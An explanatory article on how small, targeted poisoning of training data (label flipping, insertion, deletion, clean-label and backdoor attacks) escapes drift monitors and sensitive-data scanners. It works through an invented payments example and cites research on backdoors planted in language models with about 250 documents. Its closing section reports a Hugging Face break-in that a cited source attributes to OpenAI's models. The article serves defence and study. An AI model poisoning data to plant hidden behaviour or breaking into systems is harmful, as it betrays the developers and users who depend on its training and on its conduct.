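# Detecting deliberate changes to stored training data that drift monitors and sensitive-data scanners miss

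## What it means for training data to be intact

Data poisoning means adding, altering or deleting training records to change what a machine-learning model learns. The records may be card payments marked as fraud or legitimate, medical scans with a diagnosis attached, or pages of text. Organisations that store such data commonly run two automatic checks on it. A drift monitor compares the statistics of new data with those of a reference set and raises an alarm when they differ enough. A sensitive-data scanner searches for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and card numbers, and for passwords and keys. Neither tool checks whether a record is true. Someone who can write to the data store may therefore be able to alter a few hundred records in a million without setting off an alarm, and so change how the trained model treats one kind of input.

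The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

### How a model takes its rules from records

A fraud filter built by hand contains rules that a programmer wrote and a colleague can read, whereas a supervised model is trained on examples. Its developers give a training algorithm a set of records, each with a label (the answer the model should learn to give). The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the "loss", which measures the gap between the model's outputs and the labels. Since the algorithm can compare the outputs only with the stored labels, a false label counts as much as a true one.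 *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, concludes that because models learn their decision logic from data, anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

SpamBayes, an old spam filter, is a simple example of how changes to training data can alter a model's behaviour. It learns how strongly each word points to spam from the messages in which the word has appeared. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how the filter starts to score legitimate mail as spam when the messages labelled as spam contain many words from ordinary correspondence. This happens because the training examples have changed, even though the filter's code has not.

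Language models learn from text in much the same way, except that nobody has to attach labels. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the token that comes next in the text is treated as the right answer, so a false passage has the same effect as a false label. Small changes to the training data can be enough to alter a model. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites medical models that produced more harmful content after misinformation replaced 0.001% of their training tokens, with no consistent effect on standard benchmarks.

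The running example is an invented payments firm that stores 1,000,000 payment records, 20,000 of them labeled "fraud". One merchant category has 40,000 records, and 2,000 of those are fraud. Within that category, 400 records share a narrow transaction pattern, meaning a particular combination of payment details, and 250 of those are fraud. Someone relabels 200 of the 250 as legitimate and changes nothing else.

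| Group | Records | Fraud labels before | Rate before | Fraud labels after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2.00% | 19,800 | 1.98% |
| Merchant category | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5.0% | 1,800 | 4.5% |
| Narrow pattern | 400 | 250 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5% |

A short calculation gives the effect on the model. Suppose it assigns every payment in the pattern the same fraud probability *p*, and that training minimises the usual logarithmic loss. On the true labels, the pattern contributes

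L(*p*) = −250 ln *p* − 150 ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest where 250/*p* = 150/(1 − *p*), that is, at *p* = 250/400 = 0.625. On the altered labels the two counts become 50 and 350, and the minimum moves to 50/400 = 0.125. If the firm blocks payments that score above 50%, the honest model blocks the pattern and the altered one lets it through. The same is true of any threshold between 12.5% and 62.5%. (A firm cautious enough to block at 10% would still be safe, at the price of refusing a great many honest customers.)

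Real models also generalise from neighbouring records, but that does not help the firm much here. The rest of the merchant category has a fraud rate of about 4.4%, so generalising from it lowers the score further. The payments themselves have not changed, and about 250 of every 400 new ones that fit the pattern will be fraudulent.

### Three separate questions

A claim that the firm's dataset is intact could mean several things. *Byte integrity* means that the stored files are exactly those that the firm approved. *Semantic integrity* means that the labels, values and facts in the records are right and that nobody has removed anything relevant. The claim could also mean that the *learned decision*, the output that a trained model gives for a kind of input because of its training data, is the one the model should give.

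Official usage does not distinguish between these. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects about two dozen definitions from government documents. Most concern unauthorised alteration, but one requires data to be "the same as that in the source documents" and another includes preserving "quality and accuracy". Vassilev and colleagues apply the word to the model, which produces the predictions its attacker wants when its integrity is violated. NSA quotes a sensible definition from the US intelligence community that covers trust in a record's origin, conformity with business rules and, for data in transit, the verifiable absence of unexpected change. A false record in the correct format from a reputable source would still satisfy all of it.

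A file can be unchanged since it was stored and still contain false information. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a patient, Alice, who gets her health record from her hospital's web portal and uploads it to a company that trains a diagnostic model. The company can show that nobody has altered the record since the upload, but it cannot tell whether Alice edited the record beforehand or made it up. Cryptographic proof that the record came through the hospital's portal would rule out both, though it would not show whether the doctor entered the right diagnosis.

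Accountants faced this problem long before machine learning. In a 1987 paper reprinted in Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989), David Clark and David Wilson distinguished internal consistency, which balancing the books can test, from external consistency, the match between a record and the real object it represents. An employee who controls every step of a purchase can order from a fictitious company and pay for goods that never arrive, leaving the books balanced but the inventory wrong. Clark and Wilson pointed out that computers do not normally have sensors to observe the world, so they cannot check external consistency directly. They also conceded that a forecast cannot be checked until the time it covers has passed. A fraud label can be similar, since a payment that looks legitimate today may turn out to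 be fraudulent when the cardholder reads the statement.

Conversely, routine work can change records without making them false. For example, an engineer might convert every timestamp in the payments store from local time to Greenwich time. The bytes of every record change, and so does every cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents), but each record still describes the same payment. A byte comparison that raises an alarm here is working correctly, even though the records are still true.

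The truth of the records also doesn't determine whether the model makes good decisions. The firm's records could be faultless and its model still wrong about a type of fraud that criminals invented last week, because no record of it exists yet. Most decisions can also stay right when some records are false. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of clothing, then repeated the training with randomly chosen wrong labels on 20% of them. The accuracy of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell only from 84.55% to 84.35%, while that of logistic regression, a simpler model, fell by five percentage points.

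Mislabelling 1,600 of 8,000 records barely affected one model, while 200 wrong labels in 1,000,000 reverse the payments model's decision on a narrow pattern. The likely reason is that random errors are spread across all the classes and largely cancel out, whereas the 200 altered payments all fall within that one pattern and push the model in the same direction. An overall accuracy figure gives little weight to a pattern that makes up 0.04% of the data. If the firm draws its test records from the same altered store, the figure may even help the attacker, because predictions that match the false labels are scored as correct.

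### Confidentiality is a different property

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) distinguishes integrity, which means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", from confidentiality, which means preserving restrictions on access and disclosure, including the protection of personal privacy. Checks for PII serve confidentiality. In the payments store, the relabelling changes one field from "fraud" to "legitimate" in 200 records. This doesn't add or remove any names or card numbers, so a scanner reports the same findings before and after.

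Data masking, one of the privacy measures that NSA recommends, replaces sensitive values with invented but realistic ones and maintains their distribution across the dataset. A well-masked dataset can pass a PII scan because some of its values are untrue. Masking is usually harmless and often a good idea, but it shows that a clean scan is little evidence of accuracy.

Clark and Wilson argued that controlling disclosure and protecting integrity need separate mechanisms. Military systems of their day controlled disclosure by restricting which data a person could read or write, while commercial systems protected integrity by restricting which programs a person could run on the data. Even an authorised clerk could change an account only through an approved type of transaction. Participants at the 1987 workshop concluded that one computer could support both, without disputing that the tasks differ.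 *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) makes a similar division for machine learning, separating poisoning, where harm runs from data to model, from privacy leaks, where it runs from model to data. The two are not fully independent, since poisoning can make it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

### Kinds of alteration

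The payments case is an example of label flipping, in which a payment's label changes but its description stays the same. Someone can also leave the label as it is and change a value in the data, such as an amount, a merchant code or a dosage in a medical text, so that it becomes false.

Inserting records leaves every original record in place. To bring the fraud rate in the firm's pattern down to 12.5% by insertion alone, someone would have to add 1,600 records labelled legitimate, increasing the pattern from 400 records to 2,000. After a deletion, everything left in the store is still true. If 200 of the 250 fraud records were deleted, the pattern would hold 200 records, 50 of them fraud, and the rate would fall to 25%. Someone who checked each remaining record against the facts would find no error, so semantic integrity has to cover missing records too.

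In *clean-label poisoning*, every altered record still carries a label that looks correct, so a reviewer who looks for mislabelled records will find nothing to correct. The term describes how an alteration looks, and it can overlap with the types above. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a natural setting, because outsiders control the content of the files they submit to a shared collection, but somebody else labels those files with anti-virus tools. With images, Goldblum and colleagues explain, the change can be slight enough that the altered picture still resembles its original and so appears to have the right label.

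A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer tested this too, with training sets in which some images carried a small white square and a false label. The attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, was between 96.67% and 100% for every model and dataset. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. The datasets were small, the models simple and the trigger conspicuous, so the exact figures should not be given much weight, but the poisoned models passed the usual accuracy test and almost always failed when the square was present.

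The payments attack is an example of what Vassilev and colleagues call subpopulation poisoning, which affects a whole subgroup of inputs. It is not a backdoor, because the pattern already occurs in real transactions and nobody needs to add a trigger. They contrast subpopulation poisoning with indiscriminate poisoning, which damages the model everywhere and usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. They call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

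### Who can change the records

*Insiders* have the simplest route. Data engineers, analysts and database administrators need write access to do their jobs, and an employee who can both edit records and approve a new version of the dataset can make a false version the official one. *Labelling contractors* can typically change the label but not the payment details, though in the firm's case only the label matters. *Intruders with stolen credentials* can do whatever the employee they impersonate can do, and their actions will appear in the access log under that employee's name.

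*Upstream suppliers* may never log in to the firm's systems. NSA warns that data collected and curated by third parties can be wrong by accident or by design. Some large public image datasets are lists of web addresses. When an address expires, its next owner controls what later users download, although the list stays the same. NSA puts the cost of gaining enough control to poison one such dataset at as little as $60. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden model behaviour, attributes the weakness to the assumption, built into the training process, that sources are legitimate and stable. Models that generate synthetic training data are also suppliers, and *AI Integrity* raises the possibility that a compromised one would pass its hidden behaviour on to the models trained on its output.

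Whether a defender can detect a change depends largely on when it happens. Suppose a contractor assigns the 200 false labels before the firm approves its dataset. The approved files then already contain the false labels, so comparing hashes will reveal no difference. If an intruder makes the same change a month after approval, comparing hashes will reveal it immediately, unless the intruder can also replace the approved hashes. An insider with authority over both the records and the approval is in a stronger position than the contractor or the intruder. In the volume that Katzke and Ruthberg edited, Clark and Wilson proposed dividing such work among several people, so that no one person could make the system internally consistent but inconsistent with the real world.

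## What drift monitors measure and which changes they miss

Firms buy drift monitors to detect changes that occur without tampering. Customers change their habits, and a model trained on last year's payments becomes less accurate on this year's. The firm often can't measure this decline right away because it learns the true outcomes late. A bank may wait twelve months to learn which borrowers defaulted, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). In the meantime, it checks whether its current customers still resemble the ones whose data it used to build the model.

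Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes a typical procedure. For each column separately, the software calculates the distribution of values in the training data and in recent data, then computes a score for the difference between the two distributions. If the score passes a threshold the user has set, the software alerts the user.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a column's values into bins, such as bands of payment size. If *q*ⱼ is the share of reference records in bin *j*, and *P*ⱼ is the share of new records in the same bin, then

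PSI = Σⱼ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*P*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ).

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. Suppose that 50% of the reference payments are small, 30% medium and 20% large, and that the new figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The bin for small payments contributes −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022, the medium bin contributes 0 and the large bin contributes 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063.

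Traditionally, a PSI below 0.1 is read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and above 0.25 as a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues quote this scale with some reservations. By that standard, the example shows no substantial change, although a tenth of all payments have moved from small to large. *Customize Data Drift*, part of the manual for Evidently AI's monitoring tool, gives a default alarm threshold of 0.1. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.2 as the standard industry setting.

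These thresholds are the same for any number of records, although chance variation is larger in small batches. Singh drew daily batches from unchanged census data for thirty simulated days, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all thirty days. With 200 it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none. At a million records, chance variation is negligible, but the fixed threshold misses real changes because they are too small to reach it.

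PSI is particularly weak on rare labels, and fraud is a rare label. Take a column in which 2% of records carry the label "fraud". If someone relabelled 99 out of every 100 of them as legitimate, the PSI of that column would be about 0.092, still under the strictest of the thresholds above. In the other direction, the fraud rate would have to more than quadruple to reach 0.1. (One hopes that a firm that had lost 99% of its fraud labels would notice by other means.)

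### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does allow for the number of records. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of detection methods, breaks it into stages. The software collects two sets of data and takes a single column. For every value *x*, it computes *F*(*x*), the share of records at or below *x*, in each set. It then finds the largest gap between the two,

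*D* = maxₓ |*F*_ref(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|,

and converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source. The usual alarm threshold is a p-value below 0.05.

With many columns, some will pass that threshold by chance. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an empirical comparison of drift tests, uses the Bonferroni correction, so the software raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value across *K* columns is below 0.05/*K*. Singh reports that the correction reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real shifts.

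For two sets of *n* and *m* records, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly 1.36 √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)). This threshold is 0.061 for two sets of 1,000 records and 0.0019 for two sets of a million. The shift in payment sizes above has a *D* of at least 0.10, far above the threshold at a million records, so the KS test would flag it even though PSI did not.

This sensitivity is a nuisance in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male, in samples of 100,000. The KS test returns a p-value of 0.15% and rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, which the bank's analysts would think absurd. The PSI for the same change is only 0.0001. Evidently AI's software therefore uses the KS test by default only when the reference set has 1,000 records or fewer. For larger sets it uses distance measures with a fixed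 threshold of 0.1, and by default it reports drift in the whole dataset only when half of the columns have drifted. These defaults are sensible for users who would otherwise get daily alarms, but they make the monitor ignore small changes in large data stores by design.

### Tests that compare whole records

PSI and the KS test both examine one column at a time. Suppose a table has one column for the card's country and another for the payment's currency, and someone swaps the currencies of a thousand French payments in euros and a thousand Japanese payments in yen. Each column still contains the same values in the same numbers, so both measures are exactly zero, but the table now has a thousand payments in yen from French cards. Multivariate tests compare whole records and can be sensitive to such combinations.

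The best-known test for comparing whole sets of records is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. The software averages the scores separately for pairs of old records, pairs of new records, and mixed pairs. Mixed pairs are about as similar as the others when both sets come from the same source, and less similar when the sources differ. The software then shuffles records between the two sets many times and recalculates the gap each time to see how large it could be by chance. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the sets.

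*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared single-column and multivariate tests on artificial data streams in which the features keep the same distribution while the rule connecting them to the label changes. The single-column tests that underlie most monitoring, including PSI, missed the change in four of the five families of streams and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in the program that generated the data. MMD and tests on random mixtures of columns detected it in all five. However, the label was one of the columns in these mixtures, and Pullu and colleagues concede that the tests may have detected a change in its overall balance rather than in its relationship to the features.

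No test can detect a changed label unless it compares the labels. The data-drift signal in Microsoft's monitor covers the model's inputs, which don't change when someone relabels a payment. The monitor can also track the model's outputs, but after the payments firm retrained on the altered data, these would change only for the few payments in the narrow pattern.

### The 200 relabelled payments

Suppose the firm's monitor compares the altered dataset with the version before. No feature column has changed, so every PSI and every KS gap on the features is zero. The change can show up only in the label column, where the fraud rate falls from 2.00% to 1.98%. That gives a PSI of about 0.000002, and an alarm set at 0.1 would need a value roughly fifty thousand times larger.

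A significance test is more sensitive. Evidently AI's software uses a z-test for columns with only two values, although by default it does so only for small datasets. The z-score divides the change in a rate by the amount that the rate would typically vary between two random samples of *n* records:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*),

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. A score above 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

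| Group | Records | Fraud rate before | Fraud rate after | PSI | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000,000 | 2.00% | 1.98% | 0.000002 | 1.0 |
| Merchant category | 40,000 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.0006 | 3.3 |
| Narrow pattern | 400 | 62.5% | 12.5% | 1.23 | 14.6 |

For the whole dataset the z-score is about 1.0, and chance would produce a difference that large nearly a third of the time. Within the merchant category it is about 3.3, which would normally be convincing, but the firm doesn't know in advance which category to check. If it tests 1,000 categories, about fifty will exceed 1.96 by chance, and on average about one unaltered category will score as high as the altered one. A Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00005, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.1, and the altered category doesn't reach it.

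The change is obvious within the narrow pattern itself. If each payment has twenty columns with ten bins each, there are about 48 million combinations of four bins from different columns, and a z-score of about 6.1 would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing all of them. The firm could therefore, in principle, search every combination and find the change, provided that its bins fit the pattern. But fraud rates in small groups of real payments also rise and fall for innocent reasons, so most of what the search found would be genuine variation rather than tampering.

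The z-scores are also valid only if the two versions are independent samples, which they are not. Two independent samples of a million payments would typically differ by about 200 fraud labels by chance, but these versions contain the same million payments. They should be identical apart from documented corrections, and a row-by-row comparison would find all 200 changed labels.

Inserting records is easier to detect than relabelling them. The 1,600 extra payments needed for the same effect would increase the pattern's share of the store from 0.04% to 0.20%. The PSI is still only 0.003. A z-test on that share gives a score of about 33, but it helps only if someone is tracking that particular combination of payment details. Emptying a field can be harder to detect. Evidently AI's software filters out empty cells before it compares distributions, so by default its drift tests do not detect an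 increase in blanks. The manual recommends a separate test for this.

### When the altered share is too small

Multivariate tests also miss changes that affect too few rows. Pullu and colleagues took a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, gave every row an artificial label and then changed some of the labels but no features. When they changed between 5% and 10% of the labels, a fast version of MMD raised an alarm in 80% of the affected stretches of data and 3% of the unaffected ones. When they changed between 0.29% and 0.57%, it detected nothing. The second-best test, based on random projections of the data, raised alarms only slightly more often in affected stretches than in unaffected ones.

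The averages understate how much had changed, because the altered labels were all in the later part of the table. By the study's formula, about 26% of the labels in a fully affected stretch were different in the easier condition and about 1.4% in the harder one. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once, and they think other sample sizes or thresholds might lower the detection floor. It would have to be much lower to help the payments firm, whose 200 labels are 0.02% of its data.

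A classifier trained to tell the two versions apart has the same limit. Its usual score is the probability that it ranks a random new record above a random old one, so guessing scores 0.5. Even the best possible classifier with access to the labels could score only about 0.5002 on the payments data. Singh sets the alarm threshold at 0.6, and Evidently AI's default for large text datasets is 0.55.

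With language models, the altered share can be much smaller still. The 250-document experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

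The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, raising perplexity after the trigger by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant while training sets grow, a monitor that compares overall statistics becomes less useful as models get larger.

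The same held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). The attack's success depended mainly on the number of altered examples, even when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. In another experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

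The study did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that developers normally carry out before release. Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The altered documents were also crude, each with several hundred random tokens that anyone who opened it would have seen. A filter that examined documents individually would have had a fair chance of finding them, but a statistic computed over billions of tokens would not.

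### When the reference set is wrong or keeps moving

The comparisons described so far require a sound earlier version of the data, which the firm may not have. If a contractor assigned false labels before approval, the reference set contains them too, and comparing later versions with it won't reveal them. Microsoft recommends using training data as the baseline for data drift. That is good advice for detecting changes in customers, but it is unsuitable for detecting tampering with the training data, because the baseline may already contain the false records.

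Many monitors also update their reference data over time. Microsoft's ready-made configuration uses recent production data as the reference, although users can choose a fixed period instead. With a moving reference, a sudden change can raise an alarm only while the monitor is comparing data from before the change with data from after it. Once the altered records enter the reference set, they become part of the baseline for later comparisons.

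A slow change may never raise an alarm. Suppose the firm approves a new version every day and the 200 labels change over twenty days, ten a day. Each daily comparison then has a z-score of about 0.05 for the whole dataset and 0.2 for the merchant category. If the monitor instead used a fixed reference from before the first change, the scores on the twentieth day would be 1.0 and 3.3, as before.

A fixed reference is therefore better for this purpose, but it becomes outdated. As honest customers change their habits, the current data moves further from the reference, and eventually the monitor raises constant alarms unrelated to tampering. Poor sampling can cause the same problem from the start. In the Trendyol table, column-by-column KS tests raised an alarm at every position, whether or not anyone had changed a label there, because two identifier columns differed between the reference sample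 and the current data. That difference masked any effect of changed labels. Staff soon learn to ignore constant alarms, so a real change can get through even if the monitor detects it.

### Does the speed of a change show its cause?

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether the cause is ordinary drift or an attack. The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, offers a rule of thumb: gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. The agencies reason that attackers often want to affect a model's performance quickly and significantly. They intend the rule for operators who monitor the accuracy of a running system, and they give no figures to support it.

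The payments case doesn't fit the rule well. All 200 labels could change within one second, but this abrupt change would not dramatically affect any statistic the firm monitors.

Innocent changes are often abrupt. The guidance lists three causes of drift: a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware, and a merger that changes who uses which data. The switch to kilometres would alter a whole column at once. Pullu and colleagues cite a standard classification that includes sudden drift as one of four ordinary kinds, along with gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Their own tests all spiked at one point in the Trendyol table where they had not changed any labels, which they attributed to differences in traffic by time of day.

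The agencies' reasoning applies to a saboteur who wants visible damage soon, but an attacker who wants one kind of fraudulent payment to go through for as long as possible has good reason to avoid a sudden change in the figures. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) classifies poisoning attacks that appear as drift and proposes a detector meant to limit how much poisoned records affect it.

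*Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning against models that monitor networks of connected devices, while a drift detector tracked the models' predictions. When the poisoning flipped labels, the drift alarms showed no clear overlap with the altered samples. The study concludes that detected drift is not conclusive proof of poisoning, which seems right. Its result also suggests that the absence of an alarm does not prove the data is clean.

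The speed of a change is therefore weak evidence about who or what caused it. A large, sudden change deserves investigation whatever its cause, since an unnoticed conversion from miles to kilometres can damage a model as badly as an attack can. It would be a mistake to accept a change just because it is gradual.

### A case where a drift detector got in the attacker's way

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware filter with two parts. A classifier labels each file as malicious or benign, and a learned drift detector ranks files by how little they resemble the training data. Analysts inspect the least similar ones by hand. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it benign and the detector does not send it to the analysts. The poisoning was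 clean-label, meaning that the poisoned files were harmless and correctly labelled but contained a trigger.

Poisoning more files generally helps an attacker who faces only a classifier. Yang and colleagues found that the overall attack success rate could fall as the number of poisoned files rose when the drift detector was also in use.

This happens because the detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and a file counts as drifted if it lies far from the centre of every class. To rebuild a large number of poisoned files accurately, the network has to give them distinguishable positions, but space near the centre of the benign class is limited. It therefore learns to place files with the trigger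 further out. Malicious files that contain the trigger are placed there too, so the detector ranks them as strange and passes them to the analysts. The effect was clearest in the dataset with more features per file, probably because the network had to fit more information into the same small space. A second detector that used the same kind of network behaved similarly.

This is a real benefit, but it has little to do with PSI or the KS test, which compare the statistics of two datasets. The detector scores individual files by their position in a learned space, which is closer to looking for outliers in a model's representations. The attack became less successful but was still possible, and the mechanism depends on a trigger that the poisoned files share and ordinary files lack. The payments firm's 200 records have no such trigger. The detector also measures distance to the nearest class,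 so a payment that closely resembles known frauds would probably count as familiar, even if it were labeled "legitimate".

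## What sensitive-data scanners look for and why they say little about truth

Unlike a drift monitor, a sensitive-data scanner examines each record separately, so it can find a small problem in a large dataset, such as one card number among a million payments. But it has rules only for personal details and secrets. Two well-known scanners are Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, and Macie, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to its cloud storage customers. Both companies document their rules in some detail.

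### How a scanner recognises a card number, a name or a key

The simplest scanner rule is a text pattern. Microsoft's *Example 6*, a tutorial for Presidio, builds one for American zip codes, which have five digits, sometimes followed by a hyphen and four more. Any five-digit number fits, so the tutorial gives each match a confidence score of only 0.01.

Nearby words can raise the score. If "zip" appears close to the match, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower, so 0.01 becomes 0.4. A column's name can also serve as context. For many types of data, Macie requires a nearby keyword before it reports a match. AWS's *Keyword requirements for managed data identifiers* sets the usual limit at 30 characters in ordinary text. In a spreadsheet, the keyword must be in the same cell or in the column's name. According to AWS, Macie's automated discovery looks for card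 numbers only near a keyword by default, so it would probably miss a column of bare card numbers headed "field_7".

Card numbers allow a stricter test, because the issuer calculates the last digit from the others. The Luhn test doubles every second digit, starting with the one before the last and moving left. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9, then adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the invented number 4000 1234 5678 9017, the doubled digits contribute 8 + 0 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 5 + 9 + 2 = 33 and the others 0 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 0 + 7 = 27. The total is 60, so the number passes, and changing any single digit would make it fail. AWS's *Managed data identifiers for financial information* says Macie also requires 13 to 19 digits and the prefix of a known type of card.

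A checksum is the closest most scanners come to checking whether a value is right, but passing one is weak evidence that it is. The Luhn test catches typing errors, but one in ten random strings of digits passes it, and anyone can work out a valid last digit for a made-up number. A number that passes may also belong to a different customer.

Names have no checksum or fixed pattern, so Presidio looks for them with named-entity recognition, in which a language-processing model marks the words that refer to people or places. Macie detects only full names written in Latin characters, according to AWS's *Managed data identifiers for PII*. Microsoft warns that Presidio's recognisers are likely to miss some sensitive data and raise false alarms. Thoughtworks (2025), a consultancy whose teams have used Presidio, gives a similar warning.

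Scanners find passwords and keys in much the same way. Macie recognises one kind of private key by its standard headers, but for an AWS secret key it also needs to find a phrase such as "secret access key" nearby, according to AWS's *Managed data identifiers for credentials data*. TruffleHog, a scanner from Truffle Security, also tries the key on the service that issued it. This test checks the data against the outside world, which Clark and Wilson thought computers could seldom do, but it establishes only that the key works.

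### One payment, before and after relabelling

According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, Presidio returns a type, start position, end position and score for each item it finds. *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists about forty types, from phone numbers to Finnish identity codes, and none of them concerns whether a training label is correct.

Suppose the payments firm keeps names and full card numbers in its training data, although it shouldn't. The table shows the results of applying Presidio's rules separately to each field of one of the 200 relabelled payments.

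| Field | Value before | Finding before | Value after | Finding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Anna Keller | Person, characters 0–11 | Anna Keller | Person, characters 0–11 |
| Card number | 4000123456789017 | Credit card, characters 0–16 | 4000123456789017 | Credit card, characters 0–16 |
| Amount | 84.50 | None | 84.50 | None |
| Merchant type | electronics | None | electronics | None |
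| Label | fraud | None | legitimate | None |

Only the last field has changed. The two reports are identical because neither "fraud" nor "legitimate" fits a number pattern or names a person or place. The same is true of the other 199 payments. If the firm stored each payment as a single line of text, replacing "fraud" with the longer "legitimate" would move anything after it five characters to the right, but nobody would read that as a sign of tampering.

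Inserting or deleting whole records does change the report. The 1,600 extra payments described earlier would add 1,600 names and 1,600 card numbers to the findings. But counting the records would show the same increase, and a store that takes in new payments every day would grow even without tampering.

Presidio also lets users write their own recognisers. The firm could write one that flags the word "fraud", but counting the matches would only give the fraud rate, which a drift monitor can already track. To flag wrong labels, a recogniser would need the correct labels for comparison, and the payment record doesn't contain them.

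### A false sentence with nothing personal in it

The same holds for text. "Antibiotics cure influenza" is false, because a virus causes influenza and antibiotics act on bacteria. The sentence has no digits, so none of Presidio's number patterns match. It also contains no email address, web address, person, place, date or nationality. The correct result is therefore an empty list, the same as for "Antibiotics do not cure influenza".

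A sensitive-data scanner produces a finding for the sentence "Dr Anna Keller says that antibiotics do not cure influenza" because it contains a name. A firm that discarded every document with a finding would lose this true sentence but keep the false sentence "Antibiotics cure influenza". Much medical misinformation is about drugs and diseases rather than named patients, so a privacy filter would not remove it.

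### Leaked keys that give write access

Scanning does help to protect integrity in one important way, because it can find leaked keys that would let an intruder change the records.

The largest published search of training data for such keys covers Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security scanned 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 public datasets. The article says the scan covered every public dataset, but the scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 of 815,000 repositories.

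Ayrey is the chief executive of Truffle Security, which sells scanning tools and so benefits when leaked keys look like a big problem. But the firm counted only keys that the issuing service accepted, so its total is harder to inflate than a count of pattern matches.

The article is dated June 1, 2026, but that is too early for its current text, which mentions "the OpenAI and Hugging Face news" and the stolen keys involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first described the break-in on July 16, when the company did not yet know which AI model was behind it. By July 29, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) attributed it to OpenAI's models. Truffle Security must therefore have written or revised the text in the second half of July at the earliest.

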